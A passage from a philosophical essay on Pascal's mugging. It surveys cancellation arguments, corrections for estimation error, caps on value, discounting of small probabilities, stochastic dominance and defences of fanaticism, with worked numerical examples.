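There are more possibilities on each side than those involving the mugger in the alley. Hájek and Jackson argue that anyone in a stadium might secretly repay the gift of a wallet with a fortune, or instead inflict many days of misery on the giver. A stranger might also reward or punish people who keep their wallets. With 50,000 people in the stadium, that makes 200,000 kinds of possibility, and each could involve any number of days. Hájek and Jackson find it hard to see how the calculation would turn out.

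If the strangers could only reward gifts, Pascal would have a reason to give his wallet to one of them, and a larger crowd would just make it harder to choose whom. To justify keeping his wallet, he also needs the opposite possibilities.

If paying and refusing give exactly the same probability of every remote payoff, Pascal can compare them without adding up the possibilities. De Blanc's theorem suggests that the sum may not exist for either option. The only remaining difference is that Pascal keeps his wallet if he refuses, so refusing stochastically dominates paying.

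### A difference of one part in ten thousand

Exact equality is a lot to ask for. Suppose *p* is 1.0001 × 10^−16 and *q* is 10^−16. They differ by 10^−20, and if the mugger promises 10^30 happy days, the difference is worth

10^−20 × 10^30 = 10^10

or ten billion days in favour of paying. Against Bostrom's offer of 10^18 days, it would be enough for the two probabilities to agree to within 1%. Against 10^30 days, they would have to agree to within one part in a hundred trillion, and the mugger can keep raising his offer. Nobody can estimate the probability of magic to within 1%.

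Hiller and Hasan reply that some of these possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to give one side a higher total expected value. This reply uses the principle of indifference again, and one objection is that having no reason to think two numbers differ isn't a reason to think they are equal. If Pascal knows only that *p* − *q* is between −10^−20 and 10^−20, then paying could be ten billion days better or worse than refusing.

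If Pascal's uncertainty is evenly balanced between the two directions, the average difference is zero. Expected utility depends on that average, so he doesn't need to know either probability. But the balance holds only if he has no reason at all to favor one direction, and the mugger's claim gives him a reason.

### Whether the mugger's word is evidence

In the comments on Yudkowsky's original post, Tom McCabe argued that opposite possibilities cancel out. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause countless deaths in the world outside our simulation, but it might just as easily prevent them, so we don't worry about typing it. Another commenter agreed about the typing but argued that the mugger's threat is at least "a shred of Bayesian evidence" that the deaths depend on whether we pay.

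Yudkowsky was not satisfied that the opposite possibilities cancel out, even in the typing example. Causing the deaths and preventing them are different scenarios, and an AI that calculated both probabilities without trying to make them match might get slightly different numbers.

In ordinary life, threats and promises are evidence of what someone will do. A robber who says he will shoot unless he gets the money could be planning to shoot only people who pay, but hardly anyone treats the two possibilities as equally likely. But Pascal's mugger has an obvious motive to lie. One commenter suggested that someone with reality-breaking powers would have better things to do than ask for five dollars, so his asking is evidence that he lacks them. Hiller and Hasan make the same point with Bayes' theorem. A fraud is much more likely to attempt this mugging than a wizard is, so the attempt should make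 Pascal less confident that the man is a wizard.

This seems right, but it doesn't restore the balance. Let *s* be the probability that the mugger has the powers, given everything he has said. If he has them, let *a* be the probability that he rewards Pascal for paying and *b* the probability that he rewards him for refusing. The mugger's own contribution to *p* − *q* is then

*s* × (*a* − *b*)

The argument from motive lowers *s*, whereas cancellation requires *a* and *b* to be equal. Suppose Pascal's credence in the powers was 10^−16 before the mugger spoke, and the suspicious request lowers it to 10^−22. If a genuine wizard is even slightly more likely to do what he said than the reverse, say by 0.1, a promise of 10^30 days is still worth

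10^−22 × 0.1 × 10^30 = 10^7

days.

Pascal might insist that the mugger's words don't favour either direction. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* explains why this is hard to maintain. Some philosophers think testimony is a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always some reason to believe it. Pascal may think they are wrong, but he shouldn't be completely certain. If he gives them a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and thinks that in that case the mugger's word would raise *p* − *q* by 10^−17, then his expected difference is

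0.001 × 10^−17 = 10^−20

This is the figure that was worth ten billion days above.

Sanjay, who wrote the post, had proposed ignoring any argument that supports an action and its opposite equally well. Sanjay answers that we can imagine an "anti-mugger" whose reward for refusing is big enough to outweigh any advantage the real mugger has. Another commenter objects that this would undermine all reasoning from expected value. Before giving to an animal charity, for instance, one could imagine a demon who will respond to the donation by torturing everyone on Earth for as long as it takes to outweigh the good done. The objection is a good one, because opposite possibilities belong in the calculation at whatever probability they deserve, and we can't choose their stakes to get the answer we want.

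It also wouldn't help much if the unseen rewards for refusing were slightly *more* likely than the mugger's. Suppose *q* exceeds *p* by 10^−20 and the stakes are 10^30 days. Refusing is then better by ten billion days. In Bostrom's story the mugger has forgotten his gun, and this reasoning correctly leads Pascal to refuse him. But if the mugger went home and got the gun, the same reasoning would lead Pascal to let himself be shot rather than hand over his wallet, because he probably has only about 10,000 days left to live.

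Cancellation is therefore more convincing in the stadium, where nobody has said anything, than in the alley. Even in the stadium, I'd expect a secret wizard to be a little more likely to reward giving than refusing. The reply is also of limited help with more realistic long shots. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, argues that under expected utility theory we should make every decision, however minor, for the sake of humanity's long-term wellbeing. Hiller and Hasan say their reply answers this only to the extent that the tiny risks to future people have opposite counterparts. They think at least some do, but we often have evidence about which way an action is likely to affect a risk.

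The zero-probability reply requires *p* to be exactly zero, while cancellation requires *p* − *q* to be exactly zero. The second requirement is easier to defend when we are ignorant, because it doesn't require certainty that anyone is a fraud. The stadium also shows a gap in the zero-probability reply. Someone may give the mugger's threat a probability of zero because no such threat has ever come true, but the people in the stadium haven't made any threats. To keep her wallet, she has to give the crowd's secret powers a probability of zero too, or find another reason.

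### Planning for mistakes

Even if the opposite possibilities don't cancel, Pascal may have estimated *p* badly. Bostrom's mugger offered 10^18 days, which have an expected value of 100 days if *p* is 10^−16 but only a tenth of a day if *p* is 10^−19. Few people could say with any confidence which of these is the probability that a man in a dark alley will keep such a promise.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers whether allowing for such mistakes would protect Pascal. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is at work in the city. Pascal decides today which offers he will accept tomorrow, and resolves to stick to the plan even if he changes his mind in the alley. If he were sure he would judge tomorrow's evidence correctly, the best plan would be to accept every offer that then looked favourable, but he isn't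 sure he will.

In Russell's simplest model, there are two equally common types of mugger. Given how they look and behave, the evidence supports a probability of 10^−16 that a "High" mugger is honest and 10^−20 that a "Low" one is. Pascal can't tell them apart at all, and is equally likely to guess High or Low whichever type he meets. Whatever he guesses, the average probability is therefore

½ × 10^−16 + ½ × 10^−20 ≈ 5 × 10^−17

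The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises enough to make the deal look 50% better than fair:

| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Value by his estimate | Value by the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10^−16) | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 days | 0.75 days |
| Low (10^−20) | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 days | 7,500 days |

The wallet is worth one day, so Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. Pascal finds this bizarre, but the mugger fits his promise to the estimate, so a lower estimate gets Pascal a larger promise. A surprisingly low estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high.

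The model protects Pascal only from muggers who make small offers. For someone who guesses High, it halves the value of an offer, so the original offer of 100 expected days is still worth 50.

Pascal also objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his credence at 5 × 10^−17. The mugger would then fit his promise to that credence, and Pascal should accept every time. Arnauld replies that real estimates contain some information, so Pascal should give them some weight, and he could misjudge how much.

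### Errors by orders of magnitude

Russell's more realistic model assumes that Pascal's errors follow a bell curve in log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so in base 10 a probability of 10^−16 has log odds of about −16. Pascal is therefore as likely to overestimate a tiny probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold.

Estimates of a tiny probability will be too high on average even if they are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. If the true figure is 10^−15 and the estimates are 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14, their average is 3.7 × 10^−15. Overestimating by a factor of ten therefore adds much more to expected utility than underestimating by the same factor takes away.

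Before meeting a mugger, Pascal expects the correct log odds to be around −16, with a standard deviation of 2. His errors have a standard deviation of 3. According to Russell, he should then cut an estimate of 10^−12 by a factor of 225, enough to make him refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. He should cut an estimate of 10^−10 by a factor of about 5,000, and raise an estimate of 10^−20 by a factor of about 1,500.

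These figures don't seem to follow from the model's settings, although the pattern does. Combining the prior with an estimate of 10^−12 by the method Karnofsky used gives

(−16 × 1/4 + −12 × 1/9) / (1/4 + 1/9) ≈ −14.8

The middle value for the correct probability is therefore about 1.7 × 10^−15, roughly 600 times lower than the estimate. But expected utility depends on the average probability, and Pascal is still uncertain by 1.66 orders of magnitude in either direction. For a bell curve of that width on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 1,500 times the middle value. This brings it to 2.6 × 10^−12, slightly *above* his estimate. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

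| Pascal's estimate | Middle value | Average | Adjustment to the estimate | Russell's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | 7 × 10^−15 | 1.1 × 10^−11 | Cut by 9 | Cut by about 5,000 |
| 10^−12 | 1.7 × 10^−15 | 2.6 × 10^−12 | Raised by 2.6 | Cut by 225 |
| 10^−16 | 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^−13 | Raised by 1,500 | Not given |
| 10^−20 | 6 × 10^−18 | 9 × 10^−15 | Raised by 900,000 | Raised by about 1,500 |

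Either way, allowing for error lowers high estimates and raises low ones. The row for 10^−16 matters most, because that was Pascal's estimate in Bostrom's dialogue. The correction makes the mugger's offer look better at that estimate, and Russell's own figures also imply a small increase there. The averages are high because of rare cases in which the correct figure is far above the estimate, just as the mugger's offer gets most of its expected value from a small probability of a huge payoff. When Pascal's estimate is 10^−12, half of the average comes from cases with a combined probability of about 1 in 16,000, in which the correct figure is above 4 × 10^−9.

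The table also helps explain the advice about dishonest-looking muggers. The average probability rises with the estimate, so a mugger who seems more honest is more likely to deliver. If every mugger promised the same number of days, Pascal should prefer the honest-looking ones. Dishonest-looking muggers offer a better deal only because they promise more days to make up for his lower estimates.

Russell thinks allowing for error may be more useful when nobody is tailoring an offer. A donor choosing between mosquito nets and a project with a tiny chance of helping far more people has to estimate that chance herself. If she tends to overestimate such chances, she should scale her estimates down, and how far depends on the kinds of mistakes she makes. This is sensible advice, but the mugger can still win with a large enough promise, as Arnauld admits.

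A defender of the zero-probability reply could point out that the bell curve excludes the possibility that the correct probability is exactly zero. If Pascal is 99.9% confident that it is zero and otherwise keeps Russell's model, the average falls to a thousandth of what it was. But, as with uncertainty about chances, the mugger can compensate by promising a thousand times as much.

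## Which rule of choice would justify refusing

Suppose Pascal rechecks his reasoning and finds nothing to offset the promised gain of 10^18 happy days. He still assigns a probability of 10^−16 to the mugger keeping his promise, so paying is worth 100 happy days in expectation, while his wallet is worth one. He can still justify refusing if he holds that value has an upper limit, or if he denies that one should always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Philosophers have proposed several rules that take one of these approaches, and all of them have drawbacks.

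### Why every rule has a cost

The devil's offers to the dying woman show why a cost is unavoidable. Here are some of the tickets she holds along the way:

| Swaps made | Probability of any extra life | Years if she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 10^1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 10^10,000 |
| 36,824 | 10^−16 | 10^36,824 |

By the last row she is in Pascal's position in the alley, giving up something certain for almost no chance of a gigantic reward.

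Beckstead and Thomas turn this into a proof. They call a theory timid if, however strictly we define "slight", there is a slight drop in the probability of some payoff that no increase in the payoff's size can make up for. A theory is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure one. If a theory isn't timid, then under some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. We can start with one sure year, lower the probability slightly, raise the payoff until the result is better, and repeat. A finite number of slight drops takes the probability from 1 down to any positive number. (The probability can't get stuck above a positive floor, because from close enough to the floor, one slight drop reaches it and another goes below it.) If "better than"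 is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure year. The same argument works for every sure payoff and every positive probability, so the theory is reckless.

If Pascal hands over his wallet, he trades one certain day for a 10^−16 chance of something bigger. A rule that lets him refuse every finite promise at that probability isn't reckless, so it must be timid or intransitive.

Intransitive preferences could let the woman refuse, but they would expose her to a money pump, a series of trades in which her own preferences lead her to a sure loss. If she prefers each ticket to the one before it but prefers the first to the last, the devil can charge her a fee to go back to the first ticket and then repeat the trades.

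One could also give up on finding a rule. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by the devil's tickets, argues that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox, as it does with huge values. This is sensible advice for Pascal when he faces the mugger, but it doesn't identify where decision theory stops working. He will still want to use the theory when he has to decide how much to spend on protecting a large city from a small risk.

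### A limit on value

The simplest timid theory keeps expected utility and puts a cap on value. Suppose the utility of *n* happy days is

*M* × *n* / (*M* + *n*)

where *M* is a million. One day then has a utility of almost exactly 1, a million days have a utility of 500,000, and no number of days quite reaches a million. The mugger's offer can't be worth more than

10^−16 × 10^6 = 10^−10

or a ten-billionth of a day, whatever he promises. In general, with a cap of *M*, a credence of *p* and a wallet worth *c*, Pascal should refuse every promise if *p* × *M* is less than *c*.

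The cap has to be low enough. If *M* were 10^20, Bostrom's offer would still be worth 99 days. Having each extra day matter less than the last is also not enough. If the utility of *n* days were √*n*, the mugger's 10^18 days would be worth only a ten-millionth of a day to Pascal, but 10^34 days would be worth ten. The caution that Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows doesn't help either. It lets Pascal shrink the probabilities of good outcomes before multiplying them by utilities, but if he squares his probability, he gets 10^−32, and a promise of 10^34 days is worth a hundred days.

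Expected utility theorists have their own reason to accept a cap on utility. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms imply one once they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game, though not if they cover only simple gambles like the mugger's. The axioms don't determine how high the cap is.

There are two ways to understand a cap. Either extra days eventually stop being much better for Pascal, or they keep getting better but he is so averse to risk that he won't gamble for them. Both lead to strange choices at quite ordinary probabilities. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, someone chooses between two bets on a fair coin:

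| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years is already very close to the cap, increasing that to 10^80 years adds less value than avoiding one second of misery, and she should take the first bet. This follows from timidity about very large goods, not from how she treats tiny probabilities, since the coin is fair.

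A cap on value is more believable for one person's happy days than for other people's lives. The ten-billionth year of a life may add little to it, but it is hard to see why saving a stranger should matter less because many other strangers are already safe. Yudkowsky's mugger is a harder case because he makes a threat. To resist him we also need a floor, so that killing 3^^^^3 people is hardly worse than killing some much smaller number. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of floors, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

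If the cap applies to the value of the whole world, Pascal's choices will also depend on things that have nothing to do with him. Suppose a great many wonderful lives were lived in remote galaxies long ago. The world's value may then be so close to the cap that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

A cap on value can even make a long shot the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a past as happy as the present, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the historians are right, the world is already near the cap and the first policy adds almost no value, so the second may be better.

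### Ignoring small probabilities

The other timid approach leaves values unchanged and treats small enough probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, and philosophers now call it Nicolausian discounting. Under this rule, Pascal can admit that the mugger might be genuine but ignore that possibility when he decides.

Nicholas Smith proposed in 2014 that for any lottery there is some positive probability, *ε*, below which a rational person can ignore outcomes. He argued that decision-making is a practical activity and that practical rules need a margin of error, just as a building plan might allow a board to be two millimetres too wide. This doesn't clearly help Pascal, because *ε* can differ from one lottery to another. Wilkinson points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) that Smith prefers a version in which *ε* may be smaller than the probability of the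 least likely outcome whenever a lottery has finitely many outcomes. The mugger's offer has two, so Pascal might have to consider both outcomes.

Bradley Monton's version does help, because its threshold stays fixed for a given person. Monton would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game, in which every possible toss adds a dollar to the expected prize, so he must be ignoring everything after about the fiftieth toss. His threshold is therefore about one in two quadrillion. Pascal's credence in the mugger is a fifth of that, so by Monton's standard Pascal may keep his wallet.

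Monton's argument for refusing is that we live only once. Someone who accepted 10^16 independent offers like the mugger's could expect her gains to outweigh her losses, but nobody lives long enough to accept that many. Wilkinson replies that this argument is weaker for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, whose long shots can average out even if no individual's do. His reply seems right about charity, but it doesn't apply to someone considering only his own happy days.

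Wilkinson also objects to Smith's margin of error. If every rule needs a margin, so does the rule that we may ignore probabilities below *ε*. We may therefore ignore probabilities below 2*ε*, and by the same reasoning below 3*ε*, until we may ignore everything. One could reply that a margin can't be extended by a further margin. But then at least one rule has a precise limit, and Smith needs to explain why "count every probability above zero" can't be that rule.

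### Cutting one risk into pieces

A bigger problem is that a threshold gives different answers depending on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we ignore probabilities below 1 in a million, and a building has a 1 in 1,000 probability of collapsing in the next hour, which is well above the threshold. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the probability of a collapse in any particular second is about 1 in 3.6 million. If we list the seconds separately, we can ignore the risk in every one of them and enter the building.

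Good outcomes have the same problem. "Ten happy years" could be one outcome with a probability of a half, or billions of slightly different decades, each too improbable to consider.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by grouping outcomes by value. Their version, tail discounting, sets aside a payoff if the probability of doing at least that well, or of doing at least that badly, is below the threshold. It then compares the expected values of what remains and uses the extreme payoffs only to break ties. The collapsing building now counts, because the probability of something at least that bad is 1 in 1,000 however finely we divide the hour. The mugger's 10^18 days don't count, so paying him seems to mean losing a wallet and getting nothing in return.

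The repaired rule behaves oddly near the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Above the threshold, the rule gives no protection. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a 0.000011 probability of a large enough finite payoff is still better than any given sure payoff. A mugger whose tricks raised Pascal's credence to that level could take everything Pascal owned.

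Small risks also add up over many choices. Suppose a button pays a penny each time someone presses it and has a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of killing her. If she ignores probabilities below one in a million, she will ignore the danger every time. Two million presses would earn her $20,000, but she would have only a 37% chance of surviving them. Yoaav Isaacs raised this kind of objection to Smith, arguing that neglecting small probabilities can permit enormous risks for very little gain. The person pressing the button could avoid this by treating all the presses as one decision, but then her answer depends on how she groups her choices.

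Grouping choices is harder when they belong to different people. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a billion people can each fire a missile with a one in a billion chance of stopping it. If they all fire, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile works. But nobody will fire if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million.

Another objection, from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson, concerns dominance. Suppose two options have the same results in every case except one that is improbable enough to ignore, and the first option is better in that case. A discounter will see no difference between them. Martin Smith suggests in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that ordinary expected utility could break the tie. This works only for exact ties. If the safer option costs a penny more, the discounter will take the more dangerous one to save the penny.

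### Paying to get back to the start

Discounting also violates Independence, one of the standard axioms. It says that if *X* is better than *Y*, then a chance of *X* is better than the same chance of *Y*, as long as the alternative is the same in both cases. For a discounter, *X* may be a long shot just above the threshold, and making it depend on another event can push it below. Kosonen finds that money pumps based on this axiom are a difficult challenge for discounting. Here is how one could work against a woman who ignores probabilities below one in a million:

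1. She owns a ticket that gives her one happy day if two fair coins both land heads. It is worth a quarter of a day to her.
2. A dealer tells her that if both coins land heads, she may swap the day for a 1 in 500,000 chance of a billion days. That chance is above her threshold and worth 2,000 days in expectation, so she knows that she would swap.
3. Before the coins land, keeping her ticket therefore means having a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of a billion days. That is below her threshold, so she now regards the ticket as worthless.
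4. The dealer offers to withdraw the swap for a hundredth of a day. With the swap gone, her ticket will be worth a quarter of a day again, so she pays.

She ends up with the ticket she started with but has paid the fee, which she could have avoided by declining both offers.

She could protect herself by resolving to turn down the swap and sticking to that plan, a policy known as resolute choice. But if both coins land heads, she must refuse a gamble worth 2,000 days by her own rule in favour of a single day. It isn't obvious that she should care about a threshold she applied before the coins landed.

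### Known odds and guesswork

Many of these difficulties are less serious if we discount only some small probabilities. Some small probabilities are known chances, like the odds in a fair lottery. Others are averages of the chances given by rival hypotheses, as in Lewis's coin example, and partly reflect our uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

Pascal's probability of 10^−16 mostly reflects his uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. He has no theory that implies one mugger in 10 quadrillion is genuine. He also can't tell from his evidence whether the probability should be 10^−16 or 10^−20, so one could argue that he may round it down to zero. This argument wouldn't let him ignore the odds in a fair lottery, however small, because those are fixed by the lottery's design.

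This threshold is less arbitrary than Monton's because it depends on how finely the evidence can discriminate. It also doesn't require the principles of rational choice to change at a particular number. And it explains why someone might refuse the mugger but accept a fair lottery with the same odds and prize, which seems reasonable.

However, this policy doesn't help with the devil's tickets, where the odds are known. It is also doubtful as a general policy. Suppose our evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. If the missile is cheap, we should surely fire it rather than round its chance down to zero. A defender can reply that when a mistake would be catastrophic, we have practical reasons to act on a figure from the top of the range. But the mugger can make the same argument, since losing 10^18 happy days would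 be a far worse mistake than losing a wallet.

### Ignoring what would need explaining

Martin Smith suggests that we may ignore possibilities that are abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. In his sense, a possibility is abnormal to the extent that, given the evidence, it would need more explanation than its opposite. When booking a holiday, someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility that she has early Lyme disease. If she finds a bite, having the disease would need much less explanation, and she may have to take it into account.

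In the formal version, every state of the world gets a degree of abnormality as well as a probability. The agent chooses a limit, and Δ stands for the claim that no state beyond the limit is the actual one. The value of an act *A* is then

Σ Pr(*S* | Δ) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

which is its expected utility on the assumption that nothing too abnormal is going on. Smith allows people to choose by this number or by ordinary expected utility, so the theory permits Pascal to refuse but doesn't require it.

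The theory treats the mugger and a lottery differently. When a particular ticket wins a fair lottery, the result needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to be drawn. If a stranger in an alley produced 10^18 happy days, there would be a great deal to explain. Promising more days wouldn't make this any less strange, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Evidence still matters, because if the mugger tore open the sky, Pascal would have something to explain whether or not the man was genuine, and might no longer be entitled to ignore him.

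It is also harder to dismiss a risk as abnormal by dividing it into smaller possibilities. Under the axioms Smith uses, a risk made up of several possibilities is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. So if a collapse at some time in the next hour is normal enough to count, a collapse in at least one particular second must count too. The drawback is that someone could ignore a long list of abnormal dangers even if the probability that at least one is real were quite high, because the dangers would still be abnormal when taken together.

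Lundgren and Stefánsson object that we shouldn't ignore the most extreme risks, however abnormal they are. They give the example of dangerous levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith replies that a high level isn't abnormal if we know only that levels are usually low, but it would be if the materials had passed thorough tests. He accepts that his theory lets people ignore some extremely severe possibilities and thinks it should, because otherwise a far-fetched story about nuclear war could determine where someone buys groceries.

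### Refusing because paying doesn't dominate

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) defends a theory that needs neither a cap nor a threshold chosen by hand. An option is permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. This sounds far too weak. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Neither the gamble nor doing nothing dominates the other, so the theory apparently permits either.

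Tarsney proposes that dominance should take account of everything an agent cares about, including what her choice doesn't affect. An agent who cares about the total value in the world is very uncertain about that total before she acts. For any given level of total value, the gamble makes the world reach that level if she wins and the world would otherwise have fallen short by up to two lives. It makes the world miss that level if she loses and the world would otherwise have reached it with less than one life to spare. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If her uncertainty is spread widely enough that neighbouring totals are about equally probable, the gamble raises the probability of reaching each level, and so dominates doing nothing.

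So with enough background uncertainty, dominance comes close to requiring people to maximize expected value. But it is much less strict about long shots. Tarsney considers gambles with a 50% chance of causing one death, for someone who is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of its middle value:

| Possible gain | Probability of gain needed for a higher expected value | Probability of gain needed for dominance |
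|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

For the ordinary gamble the two requirements almost coincide. For the long shot, dominance requires a probability about twelve times as high.

If the probability is small enough, no payoff can make a long shot dominant. Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a probability *p* of saving an astronomical number, and her uncertainty about the background is spread over about a billion lives. Saving one life raises the probability that the world reaches a given middling level by about one in a billion, which is the probability that it would otherwise have fallen just short. The long shot can't raise that probability by more than *p*, because otherwise it does nothing. So if *p* is well below one in a billion, the sure thing is more likely to reach that level, and the long shot doesn't dominate.

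Bostrom's Pascal cares only about how many happy days he has left. If his uncertainty about that number spans about 10,000 days, keeping the wallet raises his probability of reaching a middling number by about 1 in 10,000. The mugger can raise that probability by at most 10^−16, so paying doesn't dominate refusing, and Pascal may refuse. He may also pay, because refusing doesn't dominate paying either.

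Pascal's uncertainty sets the threshold here, so nobody has to pick a number, but the threshold can be very low. Tarsney considers a billion lives a conservative figure for the uncertainty of anyone who cares about the whole universe. The observable part contains at least 200 billion galaxies, and nobody knows how much lies beyond it. If Pascal's uncertainty covered 10^20 lives, the threshold would be about 10^−20, and a mugger whose promise Pascal gave a credence of 10^−16 could make an offer that dominance required him to accept. Tarsney thinks we should accept the long shot in such cases, since the argument for dominance is stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities.

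The theory is also timid. Once the devil's payoffs are much larger than the woman's background uncertainty, she is slightly more likely to get at least most of the value of a ticket's prize by keeping that ticket than by swapping it for the next. The next ticket doesn't dominate the one she has, so she may stop swapping whenever she likes. And the theory makes her obligations depend on how uncertain she is about distant galaxies, which is strange in much the same way as a cap on the value of the world.

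### The case for paying

Some philosophers would rather accept the mugger's reasoning. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness, with an example in which someone has $2,000 to give away. One charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule probability of allowing blissful minds to live without end in the far future. A fanatic gives to the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

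Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong, but argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, and they should make us cautious. But the people in these studies rounded down probabilities that are far too large to ignore, which doesn't show that rounding down 10^−16 is also a mistake.

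The better arguments concern what the alternatives imply. One is the devil's series of swaps. Another is that someone who rejects fanaticism must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or give up Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the payoffs in two gambles by the same number shouldn't change which is better. With the cap of a million used above, a 1% chance of 1,000 days is better than one sure day. Multiplying the payoffs by a million reverses the ranking, so that a million sure days are better than a 1% chance of a billion. Many people would happily accept this about their own lives, but it is harder to accept about saving other people's, where each extra life matters as much to the person living it.

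Wilkinson also revives Derek Parfit's objection that what we ought to do shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Rejecting fanaticism makes our rankings depend on remote events of that kind. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, adds that we can't avoid fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three modest principles: preferences don't run in circles, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. A cap that some outcome reached would violate the third. A positive argument for even a weak version of fanaticism takes more contentious premises.

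Fanaticism also has a problem with dominance. The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, so a fanatic who maximizes expected value prefers it to any prize she could win. Suppose she has just played one game and can swap her winnings for a ticket to a second, identical one. She will swap whatever she has won, although before playing she had no reason to think that the second game was better. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a problem like this, even if it doesn't use expected utility. For any payoff, a reckless theory implies that there is a second payoff such that a ½ chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third such that a ¼ chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than each of its own prizes.

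In a story by Kosonen, Satan offers to toss a coin for Pascal every fifty years for a billion years. If it lands heads, Satan will create a million times Graham's number of happy planets. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next toss. The probability that it will ever land heads is one in Graham's number, which is vastly larger than 3^^^^3. Pascal accepts, and goes on accepting, because the prize is so large. It is hard to believe that he is doing the right thing, even though he is maximizing expected utility.

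Someone who rejects fanaticism may still have to act as it recommends. Suppose Pascal is almost sure that value has a cap, and handles his remaining doubt by taking an expected value across the capped and uncapped theories. The mugger can then offset the low weight Pascal gives the uncapped theory by promising more, just as he could offset Pascal's doubts about the chances. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that, on this approach to uncertainty about value, anyone with any credence in recklessness must act recklessly.

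### A pint of beer for the future of humanity

Balfour shows that the mugger doesn't need magic. In Balfour's example, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal's that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill. If Pascal's descendant buys the stranger a pint, the vaccine will supposedly be ready in time.

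Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and gives the rest of the story, if the plague is real, one in a million. Together that is 10^−15. But the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and with a billion people alive at a time, that leaves room for 10^16 future lives:

10^−15 × 10^16 = 10

Buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early anyway, and the two of them cut the figure to a tenth of a life. The mugger says this is still worth 200 days, but a tenth of the 20,000-day life he assumes is 2,000 days.

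The stakes here aren't something the mugger made up, and nobody could give the story a probability of zero on the grounds that it breaks the laws of physics. The rules in this section also treat this mugger differently from Bostrom's. The last column is for a fair lottery ticket that costs one happy day and has a 10^−16 chance of winning 10^18 days:

| Rule | Bostrom's mugger | Balfour's mugger | Fair lottery |
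|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with no cap | Pay | Pay | Buy |
| Expected utility with a cap of a million days or lives | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignore probabilities below Monton's threshold | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Permission to ignore small probabilities that are guesswork | Either | Either | Buy |
| Permission to ignore abnormal possibilities | Either | Either | Buy |
| Avoid only dominated options, with background uncertainty of 10,000 days or a billion lives | Either | Either | Either |

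Monton's threshold gives the oddest results. Pascal's credence in the brewery story is about twice the threshold, so he has to buy the pint, but he could have refused if he had been slightly more suspicious.

Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, because his everyday choices could affect the future of humanity. For example, if Pascal drives to one of two shops, he will pass some diplomatic buildings and might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's orange packaging might put a future leader in a bad temper. The mugger doesn't deny this, but says the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference will outweigh the price of groceries.
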